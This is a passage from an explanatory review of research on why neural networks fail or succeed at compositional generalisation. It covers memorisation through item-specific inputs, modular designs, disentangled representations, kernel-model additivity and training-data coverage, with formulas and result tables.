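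Both shares come from the same mode, so they stay in this ratio throughout training. Stopping early would reduce both. Changing the learning rule doesn't help either. In simulations, four alternatives to gradient descent changed how fast the networks learned but not the mapping they ended with.

### Splitting the network

If shared hidden units cause the problem, dividing the network might solve it. Jarvis and colleagues compare three designs and prove an observation about each.

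In the dense network, any progress on the colour output strengthens the first mode. That mode also links the serial-number inputs to the colour output and the colour input to the serial-number outputs, so both links are present once the network has learned anything about colour.

The second design has one module for the feature outputs and another for the serial-number outputs, but both modules receive every input. The two sets of outputs no longer share a mode, so the network can learn one without learning the other. This changes when the network learns the colour rule, but the serial-number inputs still reach the colour output, so the mapping is still not systematic. The equations again give shares of 8/11 and 3/11 for the colour output at the end of training.

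The third design divides the inputs as well. One module connects features to features, and the other connects serial numbers to serial numbers. Only this network is systematic. The result is almost true by construction, since the first module never receives a serial number. But the proofs also show that a partial division isn't enough, because the feature module's outputs become tied together again if it has to produce even one copy of the serial-number output.

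### A test with three-digit numbers

Jarvis and colleagues tested whether this matters outside linear networks by placing three handwritten digits side by side to make a number from 0 to 999. A convolutional network, a standard kind for images, had to label each number in two ways. The first used 30 outputs, ten for each digit, so a network could label a new number from digits it had already learned. The second used 1,000 outputs, one for each number, so learning one number did not help with another.

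The researchers compared a dense network with one split into two parallel streams. Each stream had half as many filters as the dense network and handled one kind of label. The split network learned the digit labels quickly, with almost no error on training or test images. The dense network could not finish learning the digit labels until it had made progress on the whole-number labels, and it did much worse on test images. Neither network generalised on the whole-number labels.

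This is good evidence that memorising whole items can damage a skill that would otherwise transfer, but it doesn't match the linear theory closely. The split network divided only its outputs, and both streams received the whole image. According to the theory, this split should not affect the final digit mapping, but it had a large effect. The two networks also generalised equally well at first and differed only later, whereas in the linear theory the unwanted share is there from the start. The damage in the image network probably came from the whole-number labels reshaping the hidden features, which a linear theory cannot fully capture. Those labels also had ten times the normal scale, though the researchers report the same effects over a wide range of scales.

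*On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) tested shared layers more widely. In one experiment, each input was a photograph of clothing averaged with a handwritten digit, and the network had to identify both. During training, each kind of clothing appeared with only five of the ten digits, and the test used the other five. Li kept the network's depth fixed and varied how many layers the two answers shared before the network divided into branches.

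Accuracy on new pairs generally fell as the answers shared more layers, in six kinds of network including transformers. Only the amount of sharing changed. Both branches received the whole input, so the correlation between clothing and digit could have caused errors in either one. Li suggests that a network learns the easier answer first and reuses its internal functions for the harder one, so it doesn't draw distinctions that the training data do not require. Li also proves that such a network never gives a new combination of answers, but the proof assumes that training always favours the model with fewer distinctions, which Li accepts may be only a tendency.

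### Any leftover counts as failure

Jarvis and colleagues prove that dense networks always use the serial numbers to some extent. They do not prove that this always leads to wrong answers, and often it would not.

With n features and k copies of a serial number of size r, the unwanted share is

kr² / (2ⁿ + kr²).

With three features and three copies, the memorised share is 3/11, or 27%. With ten features, it is 3/1,027, or 0.3%. The share shrinks as the number of objects grows because each serial-number input is on for only one object, while every object provides evidence about colour. The network still doesn't meet the definition, however small the share becomes.

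One of the failures they report is also milder than it looks. They trained networks on three of the eight objects, with one copy of the serial number at size 2, and found poor results on the other five, even for the feature outputs alone. In the minimum-norm solution, the outputs for the new objects are only 0.2 to 0.6 times as large as they should be, so the squared error is large, but they all have the right sign. If the task were to say whether an object is red or blue, the network would be right about all five.

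A weakened feature can still cause errors, especially if a conflicting cue is strong enough to outweigh it. But in that case the failure would require a misleading cue as well as memorisation.

The theorem also depends on the serial numbers being present. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) uses the same kind of mathematics and finds linear networks that learn to compose. The network gives each object a position and each relation a displacement, so learning "a is related to b" means finding a displacement that leads from a to b. The test is whether the network, given only some of the facts, learns that one relation equals two others in succession, r_z = r_x + r_y.

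Rydel proves that the training facts either force this law to hold in every solution that fits them or leave it open. When they left it open, more training on the same facts had almost no effect, but adding a single fact that connected the two ends of a known path greatly improved accuracy. After 2,000 further passes through the data, networks with one, two and three layers of weights got 77%, 100% and 100% of the untrained facts right, compared with 11% or less without the extra fact.

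The eight objects differ in that their training data never force the systematic solution. The serial numbers provide another way to fit the colour output, even when all eight objects are in training. Linear networks and gradient descent are therefore not enough to prevent composition. The failure to compose also depends on the inputs offering a redundant way to identify each item, and on the network having no reason to ignore it. Rydel's networks also had an advantage, because every fact about a relation had to use the same displacement.

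### What changes in nonlinear networks

The same research group has since extended the theory to networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) treats such a network as a set of linear pathways that switch on and off for different inputs. In the main task, the network has to give the properties of an item in a given context. Some properties are the same in every context, while others apply in only one.

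In the trained networks, some units were always on, and the others were on in every context except one. No units were specific to one context, whereas a tidier network might have one group of units for the shared properties and a separate group for each context. The same pattern appeared with three contexts and with five, and adding a second hidden layer did not remove the tendency.

The reason is that a pathway active for more of the data picks up stronger correlations, so it learns faster. A proof shows that no other arrangement of pathways available to the network would reduce the loss as quickly, although its last step compares the two remaining candidates by simulation.

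These units are entangled because their response to an item depends on the context, but they are not item-specific, since the network reuses each one across several contexts. In the linear theory, entanglement and item-specificity occur together. Because they occur separately here, finding entangled units does not show that a network has memorised its examples. The experiments do not show whether such units help with new combinations, because every item appeared in every context during training.

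A smaller experiment suggests that networks do not always learn the simplest rule available. Four points formed a pattern that needs a curved or bent boundary in two dimensions, but a third dimension separated the classes with a gap of 2Δ. A linear boundary therefore works whenever Δ is above zero, but the network learned a nonlinear one when Δ was below about 0.82, because the nonlinear rule was then faster to learn.

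They acknowledge that the method is useful only when a few pathways can describe the network. Otherwise the pathways are as hard to interpret as the individual units. The exact predictions also became less reliable with two hidden layers, where the timing of learning varied between runs.

### Finding the right division

Even if a divided network would generalise, someone has to know where to divide it. In the example with eight objects, the researchers know which inputs are features and which are serial numbers, but real data have no such labels. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to recognise red that trains on many pictures of Ferraris. It might learn to respond to the Ferrari logo, and then fail to recognise a red ball as red.

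*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks can find a suitable division by themselves. Each image contained five letters or digits from a set of 36, and the network answered questions such as "Is A left of B?", each using one of four relations. In the hardest version, each symbol that came first in a training question was always paired with the same second symbol, and the test covered all the other pairs. Every training set had a million examples, so a shortage of images could not explain any failure.

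The networks had three modules, one for each symbol and one for the relation. In the tree layout, the first two modules processed the image separately and passed their results to the third. This network answered almost every test question correctly, even in the hardest version. The chain layout used the same kind of modules, but each passed its result to the next, and this network did little better than guessing on new pairs. It did well when training covered every pair, so it could represent the task. Modules are therefore not enough for generalising to new pairs unless the connections between them also suit the task.

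Undivided networks came in between. FiLM got about 35% of the hardest test questions wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. MAC's error averaged 14%, but it was only about 0.5% in 3 of 15 runs. In those runs, different units had come to focus on different symbols in the question. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Jarvis and colleagues, who say that their results show the necessity of modular architectures, because a network without a built-in division sometimes developed a useful one. Larger undivided networks also often generalise to new combinations.

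The researchers then let the network choose between the tree and the chain during training. The results for the hardest version depended heavily on where it started:

| Type of module | Starting probability of tree | Final probability of tree | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% |
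| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

When the tree layout started with a probability of 0.1, both kinds of module failed. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that 0.1 is high for a realistic task, which has far more than two possible layouts. The training loss does little to move the model towards the tree, since the chain can also fit the training questions.

In another experiment, the tree was fixed but each module learned which words to attend to. With one partner per symbol, the average error was 27%. The left symbol then predicts the right one, so two modules can attend to the same word without causing errors on the training questions. With two partners per symbol, 9 of 10 runs were almost perfect, so a small change in the data replaced much of the earlier design by hand.

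Comparisons like these favour the modular networks somewhat. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) found that tree-shaped networks had an advantage on the same kind of task, but notes that they can't be compared directly with undivided networks, because the modular networks receive the best layout for each question in advance.

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, also found that dividing a network into modules does not in general guarantee that the modules specialise. In small networks where they could control the number of connections between modules, specialisation emerged only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) proposes separate measures for two ways a modular system can go wrong, by using its modules unevenly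 or by failing to match each module to one rule.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives the conditions for a suitable division without assuming that the network is linear. A model provably generalises to new combinations if and only if its steps match a correct way of breaking down the task and each intermediate result carries exactly the information the next step needs. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

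Li's example has three inputs, each 0 or 1. The network must work out whether the first two differ, then whether that result differs from the third. Training leaves out 100 and 110. If the network stores the intermediate result as only "same" or "different", it can handle 100, because training included 010, which also gives "different" followed by 0. But if it stores a separate code for each of the four starting pairs, the code for 10 was never followed by 0 in training, so training doesn't determine the network's answer. Like the serial numbers, the extra information does no harm during training.

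Li assumes that a network can provably generalise only if every step received its test inputs during training. A network that violates the conditions may still generalise, but its structure and training data do not guarantee it.

Many current language models use a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which some layers consist of many small networks, called experts. A router sends each piece of text to a few experts, and nobody assigns this division by hand. *RouterInterp* (2026) looked for the features that best predict when each expert is active. The top 20 features for a single expert were more related than a random collection, but they still covered many unconnected subjects. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routers send similar internal states to similar experts, so any specialisation comes from the model's representations rather than from its division into experts.

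*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found clearer specialisation by examining what experts do instead of which subjects they cover. In the later layers of one model, experts tended to perform narrow operations regardless of the text's subject, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. An expert that seems to mix unrelated subjects may therefore be performing one reusable operation. These studies describe how models divide their work, but do not measure whether a cleaner division would improve performance on new combinations.

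## The view that composable features are not enough

The networks that Jarvis and colleagues studied could memorise because every object came with a unique identifier. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) describes the usual expectation for a network that instead receives only separate factors, with one set of inputs for colour and another for shape. Such a network should handle new combinations easily, because each factor is familiar on its own. Experiments have mostly not supported this expectation. One explanation is that the layers that process the factors mix them together again.

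### Early studies of disentangled networks

Much of the evidence comes from *variational autoencoders* (VAEs). In a VAE, an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the image from that list. Some versions, such as β-VAE, add a penalty that pushes the numbers to vary independently, so that ideally one represents size, another position, and so on.

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested whether disentangled codes help networks handle unseen combinations of factors. They point out that a large earlier study by Locatello and colleagues (2019) could not answer this question because it trained networks on complete datasets. That study instead measured how well networks separate the factors and how many examples later tasks need.

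One of their datasets, dSprites, has simple white shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. For an easy test, they divided the range of each of these five factors into three and removed one of the 243 resulting combinations from training. For a hard test, they removed every image with a square in the right half, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

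All the models passed the easy test and failed the hard one, no matter how disentangled their codes were. On the hard test, models with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled models drew the most similar shape they had seen in that place. Montero and colleagues conclude that the models passed the easy test because its images were similar overall to the training images.

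They then removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values. Its overall error was lower, but it still could not generate the missing combinations. This is the clearest early case of a network that fails even when given perfect factors.

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, asked networks to report the factors instead of drawing them. They compared 17 methods and trained more than 2,000 models. Their score, R², is 100 for perfect answers and 0 for always guessing the average, and it can be negative. These are some results for MPI3D, a set of photographs of objects on a robotic arm:

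| Method | Random split | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 79 | −6 |
| SlowVAE | 89 | −17 |
| PCL | 96 | 11 |
| Convolutional network | 100 | 35 |
| DenseNet | 100 | 44 |

The first three methods are designed to produce disentangled codes, from which a small network predicts the factors. The other two are trained to predict the factors directly. No method scored above 49 on new combinations. Among the disentangling methods, more disentangled codes were associated with better scores (a correlation of 0.63 across datasets and tests), but as a group these methods did worse than direct training.

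On another dataset, 3DShapes, which shows a coloured object in a coloured room, 16 of the 17 methods scored above 93 on new combinations. Schott and colleagues suggest this is because the floor, wall and object are always in the same place. The test was also easier than the one on MPI3D, where the network had never seen the tested pairs of horizontal and vertical positions. On 3DShapes, training covered every combination of three factor values, and the held-out images were new only in how they combined four.

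Schott and colleagues also gave the small reading network the true factors, and it scored at least 99.6 on every test. This can be consistent with the result for Montero's decoder because the reading network had a simpler task. It only had to copy each factor to its output, sometimes with the sign reversed, whereas the decoder had to combine shape and position to compute the brightness of every pixel.

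### Clean only on familiar combinations

A network's factors may also look clean on the training combinations but not be clean on new ones. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) examined the codes of highly disentangled models and found that the encoders misplaced unseen combinations, usually putting them close to familiar ones. Encoders trained to output the true factor values directly made the same mistake. Many of the earlier failures therefore don't show that clean factors are insufficient, because the factors were clean only for the training combinations. The decoder with the true factor values remains the better evidence.

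The same models succeeded when the missing combinations paired a floor colour with a wall colour. Each of these factors controls its own part of the image, so a network can learn them separately. Shape and position interact because both affect the same pixels.

Later work has improved on these results, but the question remains open. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports that a model built to represent objects separately could even redraw new shapes after training on a specially designed dataset. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalisation unclear, and focuses on interacting factors, which it treats as the hard case.

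### Reading the factors by similarity

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, assume that the factors are clean and study only what happens next. Their theory concerns *kernel models*, which have fixed features and learn only how much weight to give each one. An equivalent description is that a kernel model compares a new input x with every training example:

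f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

Here K is the similarity between two inputs, calculated by multiplying their feature lists number by number and adding up the results. Training sets the weights a₁, a₂ and so on. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the minimum-norm solution, as in the linear networks of Jarvis and colleagues. Very wide networks and networks with large starting weights behave roughly like kernel models because their features hardly change during training.

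Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation *compositionally structured* if the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many factor values they share. A red circle is then as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. The simplest example is a list with one on/off number for each colour and each shape. They prove that an extremely wide network with random weights preserves this property, so the theory also covers nonlinear networks.

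For two factors, a single number S describes how the representation divides its weight between single values and combinations. S is the similarity of two items that share one value, on a scale where identical items score 1 and items with nothing in common score 0. The on/off list has an S of 0.5, so colour and shape together account for all of an item's similarity to itself. If S is 0.4, they account for 0.8, and the other 0.2 comes from the combination, as if the network also had a weak detector for red circles.

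Nonlinear layers create this extra part even though the input contains only separate factors. For random networks of ReLU units, Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the combination's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, so an extremely deep network of this kind acts like a look-up table. Jarvis and colleagues had to include item-specific features in the input, but here the network's layers produce them.

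### Adding up familiar parts

Suppose that red circles are missing from training. A red circle shares its colour with some training items and its shape with others, but it matches none of them on both. The model's output is therefore

f(red circle) = S × (total weight of the red items) + S × (total weight of the circles).

The first part depends only on the colour and the second only on the shape. So if red circles did not occur in training, the model can only add a value for red to a value for circle, whatever the task. The output for a combination that occurred in training has a third part, equal to (1 − 2S) times that item's own weight. This third part lets the model fit any training set when S is below 0.5.

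The general theorem covers any number of factors. On a new input, a kernel model with a compositionally structured representation adds up one value for each part of the input that occurred in training, where a part can be a single factor value or a combination of some of the input's factor values. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this *conjunction-wise additivity*. With three factors, for example, the model can use a value for a familiar pair even if the three values never occurred together in training.

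The theorem distinguishes the tasks such a model can generalise on from those it can't. The model can generalise on *symbolic addition*, for example, in which each symbol stands for a hidden number and the model has to add the numbers for two symbols. It can do so because the correct answer is already a value for one symbol plus a value for the other.

*Transitive equivalence* is impossible. Suppose that A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model has to give a positive answer for two items from the same group and a negative answer otherwise. Training might include A with B, B with C, D with E, E with F, and B with E. A person could work out the answers for A with C, A with F, D with C and D with F. But if the model can only add a value for each item, then

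f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C),

because both sides add up the same four values. The left side should be positive and the right side negative, so no choice of values works. More training on the same pairs can't help, and neither can a different S.

A similar-looking task, *transitive ordering*, is possible. The model learns that A ranks above B and B above C, and has to work out that A ranks above C. It can do this by giving each item a rank and subtracting one rank from the other.

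Additivity also suggests why Montero's models had trouble with interacting factors. Suppose a decoder has learned to draw squares and hearts on the left, but only hearts on the right. If it can only add a picture for each factor value, it will draw

square on the right = square on the left + heart on the right − heart on the left.

The two left-hand pictures add nothing to the right half of the image, so a heart appears there. The more disentangled models also drew a familiar shape in the new position. Their features changed during training, so the theory does not strictly apply to them, but it also fits their success with floor and wall colours. These colours occupy separate pixels, so adding them gives the correct picture.

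### Memorisation leak

A kernel model can still get an additive task wrong. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's main example of symbolic addition, the hidden numbers run from −4 to 4, and training includes only pairs that contain a 0. This leaves 64 of the 81 pairs for testing.

One example is the training pair 3 and 0 when S is 0.4. The 0 contributes nothing, because the positive and negative examples that contain it cancel out. The value for 3 and the memorised pair contribute in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2, so the value adds 2 and the pair adds 1, which gives the right answer of 3. When the model first encounters 3 and 3, it has no memorised pair to use. Each 3 contributes only 2, so the answer is 4 instead of 6.

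Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorisation leak*. As with the serial numbers, the minimum-norm solution relies partly on item-specific features, here those for whole combinations, and their contribution disappears on new inputs. The true sum is multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where p is the number of symbols that training pairs with every other symbol. (The formula assumes that these symbols' values average zero, as do the values of all the symbols.) In the example above, p is 1. The formula gives these results:

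| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S = 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| S = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

With p = 4, every symbol appears in at least four different pairs in each position. All of these pairs strengthen the symbol's own value, while only one example strengthens each memorised pair. According to the formula, it makes no difference whether the new numbers lie inside or outside the range of those p symbols.

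A leak matters less if the model only has to choose between names. In the earlier grid with two shapes per colour, red circles are missing from training. Suppose a kernel model has one output for each shape and learns to give 1 for the right shape and 0 for the others. With S at 0.4, its outputs for a red circle are 0.74 for "circle" and 0.07 each for "square" and "triangle". The output for "circle" is below 1 but still by far the highest, and in this grid it is the highest for any S above zero.

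Keeping the factors entirely separate, with S at 0.5, would prevent the leak, but the model would then have no features for combinations and could not learn even the training examples for transitive equivalence. This counts against the idea that clean features are enough, because some tasks require the network to mix the factors, and mixing them lets it memorise.

### Shortcut bias

A misleading cue weakens generalisation further, as in the green-circle test that Dasgupta and colleagues used, where colour determines the name. If training contains one green and one purple diamond, a kernel model with S at 0.4 gives the green circle a score of 0.67, where 1 is full confidence in the right name and a negative score means the wrong name. Adding a purple circle to training lowers the score to 0.47. Shape now gives the right name for two of the three training items, so the model relies on it a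 little and memorises the exception.

The effect can be strong enough to reverse the answer. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's *context dependence* task, each input has a context and two features. Each feature has six possible values, three in category 1 and three in category 2. In one context, the model has to give the first feature's category, and in the other, the second feature's category. The held-out inputs all have a first feature in category 2 and a second feature in category 1.

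Additivity does not rule this task out. Every context has occurred with every value of each feature, so the model can learn a number for each of these pairs. In the first context, the pairs with the first feature would determine the answer and the pairs with the second would contribute zero. In the second context, it would be the other way round.

The training data also offer a shortcut. In the hardest version, training leaves out all 9 feature pairs of the critical kind, in both contexts. Of the 27 feature pairs that remain in the first context, 18 have the answer "category 1". In the second context, 18 of 27 have the answer "category 2". The context alone therefore gives the right answer for 2/3 of the training data, but it is wrong for every held-out input. The shortcut is weaker when training leaves out fewer pairs:

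| Feature pairs held out, of 36 | Context alone, on training data | Context alone, on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18/27 = 67% | 0% |
| 4 | 18/32 = 56% | 0% |
| 1 | 18/35 = 51% | 0% |

Kernel models got either all or none of the held-out inputs right. In the hardest version, they succeeded only if the representation gave enough weight to pairs of factor values relative to single values. This relative weight depends on details such as the number of layers and the kind of unit. In the two easier versions, a much wider range of representations worked.

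The models that failed had put large weights on the context and on complete combinations of all three factors. They used the context, which was the wrong factor, to fit most of the training data and memorised the exceptions. Each strategy made the other possible, because the context alone could not fit all the training data, and using it left only the exceptions to memorise.

Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity could explain why studies of disentanglement have disagreed so much. Two studies could use equally disentangled factors and get opposite results because their networks had different depths, or because they left out different numbers of combinations.

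### Tests on image networks

To test whether the theory applies to ordinary networks, Lippl and Stachenfeld replaced the symbols with images. They gave convolutional networks handwritten digits from MNIST. They gave residual networks (deep convolutional networks with connections that skip layers) and vision transformers photographs from CIFAR-10. Each kind of image, such as a particular digit or a truck, stood for one symbol, and they shuffled these assignments for each of ten runs.

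On symbolic addition, all three kinds of network gave answers for new pairs that were too close to zero but still roughly proportional to the true sums, as the theory predicts. Using a larger training set or moving the two images further apart reduced this shrinkage. Greater distance makes it harder for a convolutional network to form features that combine the images. Distance had a much smaller effect in vision transformers.

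Accuracy on the context task also followed the theory. All three kinds of network did better than chance when training left out one or four feature pairs, and worse than chance when it left out nine. A network that had merely failed to learn the task would score at chance, so these networks had learned something that led them to the wrong answer.

The formula for the leak did not predict the right amounts. The theory requires fixed features, but S changed substantially during training in the convolutional networks, so their features were not fixed. A higher S at the start generally went with less shrinkage, but not by the predicted amount. The residual networks and transformers also did not fit the training data perfectly, which may have affected their results.

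Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested the codes of 1,800 models that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites. The codes scored between 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale where 0, the ideal, means that similarity depends only on the number of shared factor values and 1 means that it is unrelated to them. Kernel models that used these codes still behaved additively on average, and none could generalise on transitive equivalence. But errors on symbolic addition were not smaller when S was higher, so this part of the theory failed for the kind of representation that the earlier studies had used.

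### When the features can change

The theory covers factors with separate categories, such as red and green, and outputs that are single numbers, but not sequences of varying length. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test very large models such as language models. They consider the restriction to kernel models the theory's most important limit, because most networks change their features as they learn.

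In their own experiments, they trained networks with one hidden layer on transitive equivalence, starting from either large or very small weights. With large starting weights, the features hardly changed and the networks failed on new pairs, as the theorem requires. The features changed much more when the weights started very small, and those networks classified the new pairs correctly.

The successful networks had learned to treat equivalent items alike. Training favours solutions with few active units, so the network used the same unit for A with B and for B with C. That unit had identical weights for A, B and C, so it also responded correctly to A with C. The unit is entangled but not item-specific, because it serves a whole group of pairs. Convolutional networks could also learn the task from images of digits, but only when the digits were some distance apart.

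Changing features can also remove the memorisation leak. When training included every pair that contained −4 or 4, ReLU networks gave exact sums for all the numbers in between. The kernel formula predicts sums that are too small whenever S is below 0.5. When training used −2 and 2 instead, the networks were exact between those numbers but not outside them.

The context shortcut was harder to remove. Networks whose features could change still failed the hardest version of the context task because they relied on the context. They consistently passed the versions in which training left out only one or four feature pairs.

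## The view that varied combinations make features composable

In Lippl and Stachenfeld's context task, networks failed when training left out nine feature pairs but passed when it left out four or one. The training data may therefore determine what kind of features a network learns. On this view, networks trained on only a few combinations learn shortcuts, while those trained on many learn separate factors that they can recombine. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) argue directly for this view in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They trained image networks on grids of different sizes, then measured accuracy on new combinations and the geometry of the networks' internal features.

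### Grids with n values and k partners

Each grid has two factors with n values each, which makes n² combinations. In training, every value appears with k partners, and the other n(n − k) combinations form the test set. The partners shift by one from each value to the next and wrap around at the end. With k = 2, the first colour appears with the first and second shapes, the second colour with the second and third, and the last colour with the last and first. When n = 3 and k = 2, this is the earlier grid with two shapes per colour, except that the names are in a different order.

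The main network was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, trained from random starting weights. It predicted both factors using two linear output layers on top of shared features. The researchers kept whichever version of each network did best on the test combinations. This makes the networks' results look better, so the failures are more convincing and the successes less so.

With n = 3 and k = 2, accuracy was close to 100% on familiar combinations and much lower on new ones. On coloured digits, for example, digit accuracy fell by about 78 points, to roughly 22%. As in the earlier grid, a colour shortcut would explain why this is below the 33% expected from guessing. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one factor fell much less, by 3 to 17 points. This looks more like reliance on the wrong factor than memorisation of combinations, which would probably have lowered accuracy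 on both factors.

Uselis and colleagues then trained networks on up to four times as many images of the same combinations. Accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80 points lower than on familiar ones. This result is weaker than it sounds, because each value had only one partner in training (n = 3, k = 1). As in the earlier example with one shape per colour, a network can read one factor and infer the other from it without training errors. On a held-out image, such a network gets at most one of its two answers right, so its average accuracy cannot exceed 50%, however many images it trains on.

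A repeat with k = 2 on MPI3D, the photographs of objects on a robotic arm, provides better evidence, and more images did not help there either. In another comparison, doubling the images from 60,000 to 120,000 lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on new combinations from 66.0% to 57.3%. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* reports the same pattern for image generators. Spreading a fixed number of images over more combinations raised accuracy, but adding images per combination did not. At 75% coverage, generators trained on 10,000 images got both colour and shape right on every held-out combination.

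### Coverage and correlation

More partners per value also weaken the correlation between the factors, so the improvement might come simply from removing a shortcut. Knowing the colour narrows the shape from n options to k, which cuts the loss from ln n to ln k. Colour alone therefore removes a share of the loss equal to 1 − ln k / ln n. The table compares this share with the accuracy of ResNet-50s trained on 60,000 images:

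| Images | n | k | Coverage | Loss that the other factor removes | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 10 | 4 | 40% | 40% | 66.0% |
| Coloured digits | 10 | 8 | 80% | 10% | 95.1% |
| Irregular drawn shapes | 14 | 13 | 93% | 3% | 80.1% |

On the coloured digits, accuracy rose as the correlation weakened. But the network still got about a fifth of the answers wrong on the drawn shapes, where the two factors are almost independent. The shapes were designed to be hard to tell apart, which may partly explain the errors.

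Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose as the number of values, n, increased at a fixed k, on all four datasets they tested this way. If only correlation mattered, accuracy should have fallen, because going from three values to ten with two partners each lowers coverage from 67% to 20% and raises the share of the loss that a shortcut can remove from 37% to 70%. They conclude that variety in the values themselves helps, although the experiments do not show how. The result also means that no single percentage of coverage can be the threshold for every grid.

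### Three phases

To find out what changes inside the networks, the researchers compared networks trained with different numbers of partners, keeping n at its maximum. They used three measures:

- Decodability is the accuracy of a linear probe trained on examples of every combination, including those that the network itself never trained on.
- Linearity (R²) is the share of the variation in the network's codes that remains when each code is replaced by a sum of one vector per factor value. It is 1 for a linearly factored representation.
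- Orthogonality is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of one factor and those of the other. It is 0 when they are at right angles.

They describe three phases, which are differences between networks rather than stages in the training of one:

| Coverage | Decodability | Linearity and orthogonality | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | below 80% | entangled | at chance |
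| 25–75% | 100% | beginning to appear | 60–80% |
| 75–100% | no further gain | R² above 0.8, cosine below 0.1 | above 90% on most datasets |

These boundaries are best read as rough ranges in a gradual change. This version leaves out coverage between 10% and 25%, while the paper's own summary starts the middle phase at 10%, describes it as lacking linear structure, and puts the cosine limit at 0.2. The drawn shapes are an exception, since the network reached only 80.1% on them with 93% coverage.

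In the middle phase, a probe can recover both factors perfectly, yet the network often gives the wrong answer on new combinations. The probe has an advantage because it trains on every combination. Suppose the code for orange squares is out of line with the codes for other squares and other orange objects. A straight boundary fitted to the other codes can then put orange squares on the wrong side, even though a slightly different straight boundary would classify everything correctly. Adding orange squares to the training data moves the boundary. This correction isn't needed if each object's code is the sum of a code for its colour and a code for its shape.

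Changing the coverage changed both accuracy and geometry, so these experiments alone don't show that linear structure caused the better accuracy. The argument for a causal link is mathematical.

### Two partners per value

Suppose that there are four colours and four shapes, that the code for every combination is a colour vector plus a shape vector, and that training covers these eight cells:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
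|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | trained | trained | | |
| Green | | trained | trained | |
| Blue | | | trained | trained |
| Yellow | trained | | | trained |

If the code for red circles is (5, 4), for green circles (3, 5) and for green triangles (1, 4), then the code for red triangles must be

(5, 4) − (3, 5) + (1, 4) = (3, 3).

As in the introductory example, the vectors for green and circle cancel, and three trained cells are enough to determine each of the eight missing ones. Each of the two numbers in these codes depends on both colour and shape, so a factor can be composable without having its own unit.

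Uselis and colleagues prove that with this wrap-around layout, two partners per value are enough to build a linear classifier that gets all the missing combinations right, however large n is. They assume that the colour and shape vectors together span 2n − 1 dimensions, so that no value looks like a mixture of others. For a four-by-four grid, this requires codes of at least seven numbers, so the two-number codes above illustrate only the arithmetic. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail when there are many values.

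It matters which values are paired, as well as how many partners each has. Suppose instead that red and green appear only with squares and circles, and blue and yellow only with triangles and stars. Every value still has two partners. But adding (0, 10) to the vectors for red and green, and subtracting it from those for square and circle, leaves all eight trained codes unchanged while moving the code for red triangles from (3, 3) to (3, 13). The trained cells therefore do not determine the missing codes. They do so only if they are linked, meaning that any trained cell can be reached from any other by changing one factor at a time and passing only through trained cells.

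The wrap-around layout always passes this test. The proof counts 2n independent equations, or eight here, but one follows from the others, so only seven are independent. Seven are enough, because the only remaining freedom is to subtract a constant from every colour and add it to every shape, which leaves every combination's code unchanged. The unlinked layout has only six independent equations, which is too few.

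A classifier may still get unlinked cells right through its inductive bias. If each colour and shape has its own on/off input, the smallest weights that fit the eight trained cells give a red triangle a score of 0.75 for "red" and 0.25 each for "blue" and "yellow". The highest score is for "red", which is correct, but other weights that fit the training data equally well give a wrong answer.

The proof also assumes that the codes are additive for every combination, including those missing from training. Networks trained from scratch developed such codes only at high coverage. Two partners per value are therefore enough to train a classifier on composable features, but may not be enough to produce those features.

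### CLIP, DINO and the gaps in web data

Models trained on large collections of images might already have such features. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, which learns by matching images with their captions, and DINO, which learns from images without labels. They kept the models' features fixed, calculated a vector for each value from its combinations with two other values, and used these vectors to classify new combinations.

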